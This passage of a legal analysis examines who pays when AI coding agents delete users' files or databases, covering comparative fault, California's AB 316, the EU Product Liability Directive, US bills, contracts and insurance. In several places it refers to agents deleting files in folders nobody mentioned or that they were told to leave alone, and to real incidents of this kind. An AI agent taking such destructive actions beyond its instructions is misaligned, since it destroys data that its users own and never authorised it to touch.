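States also differ on how much a user can collect from one company when two share the fault. Suppose a user loses $50,000 and is 10 percent at fault, the AI company is 30 percent at fault, and the company that makes the harness is 60 percent at fault but bankrupt. Under proportionate liability, the user can collect only $15,000 from the AI company. Under joint and several liability, the user can collect $45,000 from it. Nguyen and colleagues suggest applying joint and several liability to anyone who deploys or uses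 generative AI without reasonable care. That would help a victim when jurors shift the AI's share of the blame to a user who cannot pay, but not when they shift it to the victim.

### When a warning can replace a safer design

Under the *Restatement*, a maker cannot rely on a warning alone if it could reasonably have designed the danger out of the product and the warning leaves much of the danger in place. Warnings are for dangers that can't be removed without making the product less useful, such as the sharpness of a kitchen knife. An agent that tidies folders has to be able to delete files, so the vendor can warn about that. But the agent does not need to delete files permanently from folders nobody mentioned, so a warning about that may not be enough.

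Approval requests complicate this, because the vendor supplied the safer design and the user switched it off. New York's highest court considered a similar choice in *Scarangella v. Thomas Built Buses* (1999). A school bus company had declined an optional reversing alarm, and a bus without one hit an employee while backing up. The court held that a manufacturer is not liable for leaving out an optional safety device if the buyer knows the product well and knows the device is available, the product is reasonably safe without the device in some normal uses, and the buyer is in a position to weigh the risk.

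A programmer who turns off approvals on a test machine with nothing valuable on it fits this description, but a beginner who turns them off because they can't understand the requests does not. The *Scarangella* reasoning also covers only the missing device. If the agent deletes files outside its folder because the harness mishandles links, a user who turned off approvals did not knowingly accept that fault.

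### California's ban on blaming the AI

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (AB 316, 2025) bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the alleged harm. The rule took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts, which calls it "narrow but targeted".

The rule applies to users as well as vendors. If a car rental firm sued PocketOS in California over its lost bookings, PocketOS could not defend itself by arguing that the agent had acted alone. It would have to show that it had been careful, or that somebody else was at fault.

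AB 316 also leaves the vendor's most useful arguments in place. A vendor can still dispute that its agent caused the damage, argue that nobody could have foreseen it, or present evidence of the "comparative fault of any other person or entity", including a user who switched off approvals or kept no backup. California's general negligence rule already made an exception for harm that people carelessly bring on themselves. AB 316 could even encourage vendors to blame users, because it stops them from blaming the machine. It would allow a defence like Amazon's statement that the Cost Explorer outage was "user error, not AI".

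AB 316 may have little practical effect, because the California Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had successfully blamed an autonomous AI. Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, feared that courts might read the bill as banning all evidence of how an AI system behaved. In September 2025 the California Legislature amended the bill to clarify which defences and evidence remained. Claimants must still prove their whole case, and AB 316 gives them no new right to see a vendor's logs.

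### The European directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) protects consumers much more. It makes manufacturers pay for damage from defective products even if the manufacturers were not careless. It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, a date the EU corrected in May from 9 December. The 1985 rules still cover earlier products. But if a software update substantially changes an older agent and makes it riskier in a way the vendor had not planned for, the updated agent can count as a new product.

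The directive explicitly covers software, including AI systems that people use over the internet. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect, given its foreseeable use. Foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as mistakes by someone who is not concentrating. According to the preamble, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour also remains liable for harm that behaviour causes.

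These rules would make it hard for a vendor to defend a careless agent by pointing to a list of warnings. But if the user asked for the deletion, or gave an instruction that any careful assistant would have misunderstood, the vendor could argue that the agent was as safe as people can expect and therefore not defective.

Claimants still have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. If they present enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, such as the agent's log or earlier complaints. The court presumes that the product was defective if the vendor refuses, or if there was an "obvious malfunction" in foreseeable use, which might cover an agent that deletes files it was told to leave alone. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that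 a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely.

The vendor can try to rebut each of these presumptions and can ask the court to make the user disclose evidence too, including the prompt and settings. A claim of user error would therefore get more scrutiny in court than in a press statement. That scrutiny may still fall short of a replay test, because courts can order a company to compile the evidence it has, but the directive does not clearly allow them to make it run the agent another hundred times.

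A user's own fault can reduce or eliminate their compensation. The preamble gives the example of someone who carelessly fails to install an update, and a court could treat switching off approvals in the same way. But another person's fault does not reduce what the vendor owes the victim. If a man's defective agent wrongly deletes his sister's photographs from a shared computer, the vendor owes her full compensation, however carelessly he set the agent up. The vendor might then try to recover part of the money from him under national law.

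If a company builds a defective model into its agent, the victim can claim the whole amount from either the company or the model's maker. The model's maker can escape liability by proving that the other company's design or instructions caused the defect. The directive forbids both from using a contract with the victim to exclude or limit this liability, so a $100 cap would have no effect.

Vendors are not liable for a defect that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, and this defence may matter for model behaviour. The test is the most advanced knowledge available, so a vendor cannot use the defence merely because it never looked for the defect. Under the directive, a product is also not defective merely because the company later released a better version, so retraining a model does not by itself prove that the old one was defective.

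### A family's photographs and a firm's database

The directive's biggest gap is work-related damage. It compensates only natural persons, not companies, and it covers the destruction of data only if nobody used the data professionally. Physical property gets wider protection, so a laptop used for both work and private life is covered, while a file used for both is not. The European Union says it excluded data used for work to avoid too many lawsuits.

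Suppose a defective agent deletes a family's photographs and, in a separate accident, a small firm's customer database.

| Question | Family's photographs | Firm's database |
|---|---|---|
| Can the owner claim under the directive? | Yes | No, because it is a company |
| Is this kind of data covered? | Yes, if private | No |
| Does the contract's cap apply? | No | Usually yes |
| What could the owner recover? | Repair costs, and perhaps something for distress | Whatever the contract and other national laws allow |

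The family has the better claim but may not get much money. It can recover the cost of a specialist restoring the pictures, but if they cannot be restored, their market value is probably close to nothing. Compensation for distress depends on national law. If the family can download free copies from another service, it may have no financial loss.

The firm may have lost $50,000 and still have no claim under the directive. A freelance photographer who works alone would have no claim either, because the pictures are professional data. Most of the costly accidents with coding agents involve professional data, so the directive would not have helped PocketOS, SaaStr or Baude. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that the directive also does not cover money that an agent simply loses, for example by making a bad payment.

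### Which countries are ready

Consumers cannot normally sue a private company under an EU directive itself. Each country has to pass a law to implement it, and the deadline for the Product Liability Directive is 9 December 2026. In late summer, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as the only countries that had passed theirs. Twelve had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain and Portugal, had made no known public progress.

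Germany has since joined the first group. Its parliament scheduled the final vote for 8 October (Hausding 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*) and passed the law, which applies from 9 December (Nicolas 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). Austria is late. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky 2026) reported on 4 December that the government had not yet put a bill before parliament. Courts in late countries must interpret their existing law to match the directive as far as they can, but they cannot rewrite that law.

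National laws will also differ in places. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, updated August 2026) reports that Finland's draft does not let companies argue that nobody could have discovered the defect, while most of the other countries it lists keep this defence. If a fault in a model is newly discovered, a family in Helsinki could therefore win a claim that a family in Berlin would lose. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden also propose easier conditions for claimants who struggle to prove a technical defect. The EU's courts may have to decide whether the directive allows that.

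### Colorado and Congress

In 2026, Colorado replaced its earlier AI Act with a law that, according to Nguyen and colleagues, holds the companies that develop and deploy an automated system each responsible in proportion to their fault. The rule applies only to discrimination claims over important decisions that such a system influenced, so it would not cover a dispute between an AI company and the maker of a harness over a deleted database.

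Congress has not passed a general AI liability law, and two Senate bills from 2025 would move the law in opposite directions. The AI LEAD Act, from Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue their developers in federal court over defective designs and inadequate warnings. This would settle whether software is a product, a question that still divides American courts. The RISE Act, from Cynthia Lummis, a Republican, would protect developers from many lawsuits over mistakes their systems make when professionals such as doctors or lawyers use them, if the developers publish enough about how the systems work and where they fail. Professionals would bear more of the risk but get information that vendors now often keep private. Both bills lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

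### Why businesses depend on contracts and insurance

Business customers have fewer protections because courts assume they can look after themselves. In *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), ship turbines had failed and damaged only themselves. The US Supreme Court held that the companies using the ships could not sue under product liability law, because contract law should govern products that fail to do their job. Many American courts apply similar limits to purely financial losses. If an agent destroyed a firm's database, the firm could argue that the database was separate property, but not all courts treat data as property.

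Courts also enforce limits on liability more readily between businesses. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which American states use for sales of goods, a clause that excludes compensation for injuries from consumer goods is presumed to be unfair, while a similar clause for commercial losses is not. Many courts refuse to enforce a limit when the vendor was grossly negligent, even if the contract makes no such exception. Otherwise, a firm on a $20 plan is probably bound by the vendor's cap, even though it had no chance to negotiate it.

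ActuIA reports that the bank JPMorgan also makes customers bear the losses from their own AI agents. This policy is easier to defend than an agent vendor's refusal to pay, because the bank did not build the agent.

Insurance can pay for losses the contract leaves out, if the policy covers this kind of accident. Ordinary business liability policies often exclude damage to data. A cyber policy may cover the cost of restoring data, but some policies require a security breach, and a deletion by an agent using a valid token may not count as one. Reed Smith advises companies that could face claims under the directive to check their product, cyber and technology policies for gaps, including data loss. A firm that uses agents should ask its insurer whether the policy covers a deletion that nobody ordered and no outsider caused.

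Suppose the firm's policy pays $40,000 of its $50,000 loss. The insurer usually takes over the firm's right to sue the vendor, but the same contract limits its recovery to a few hundred dollars at most. The insurer can reduce future claims more easily by requiring its customers to keep separate backups. Insurance therefore tends to improve users' precautions and does little to make vendors retrain their models. That could change if insurers collected enough claims data to compare agents and charged more to customers who used the riskier ones.

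### Arguments against wider liability

Wider liability can raise prices, as its opponents argue, and still lower customers' total costs. In the earlier example with 10,000 customers, each customer pays $240 a year for a subscription and loses an average of $500 to deletions, for a total of $740. If the vendor had to pay for all the deletions, it would retrain the model for $100 per customer and still expect to pay $250 per customer in compensation. The subscription would rise to $590, but that would be the customer's total cost because the vendor would cover any losses.

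Legal fees as large as the compensation would eliminate this saving and bring the total to $840. A modest fixed payment for clear failures, such as breaking an explicit instruction, would keep legal fees low but leave large losses mostly uncompensated.

Wider liability could also discourage people from publishing open models, which anyone can download and change. The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a company builds such a model into a product it sells, the company is liable rather than the volunteers who made the model. This is sensible, because the company can test the finished agent, while the volunteers can't control how the company uses their work. But the company would have nobody to share the cost with, so it might choose a commercial model instead. The exemption is less clear for a company that gives its model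 away to attract paying customers.

A third worry is that compensation would reward careless users. The directive lets courts reduce or refuse compensation when the user was at fault, and American rules on comparative fault do much the same. These rules handle carelessness better than a contract that makes the user responsible for "all Actions", because a court can distinguish someone who ignored a clear warning from someone who could not have prevented the deletion. But courts may disagree about what a careful user does. Until they have decided some cases, neither vendors nor users will know whether a user who failed to keep a backup loses a tenth of the compensation or all of it.

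European politicians are still arguing about whether to go further. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability that would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared a harmful AI system to an exploding phone charger, whose maker has to pay for the damage. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the EU's AI Act already provides a full set of rules.

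The phone charger comparison is weaker than it looks, because the new product directive already treats software much like a charger when it destroys private data. Kokalari's reply is also incomplete, because the AI Act regulates how companies develop and sell AI systems but does not give a firm compensation for a lost database. A further law would make the most difference for business losses, but covering them would also be the most expensive part.
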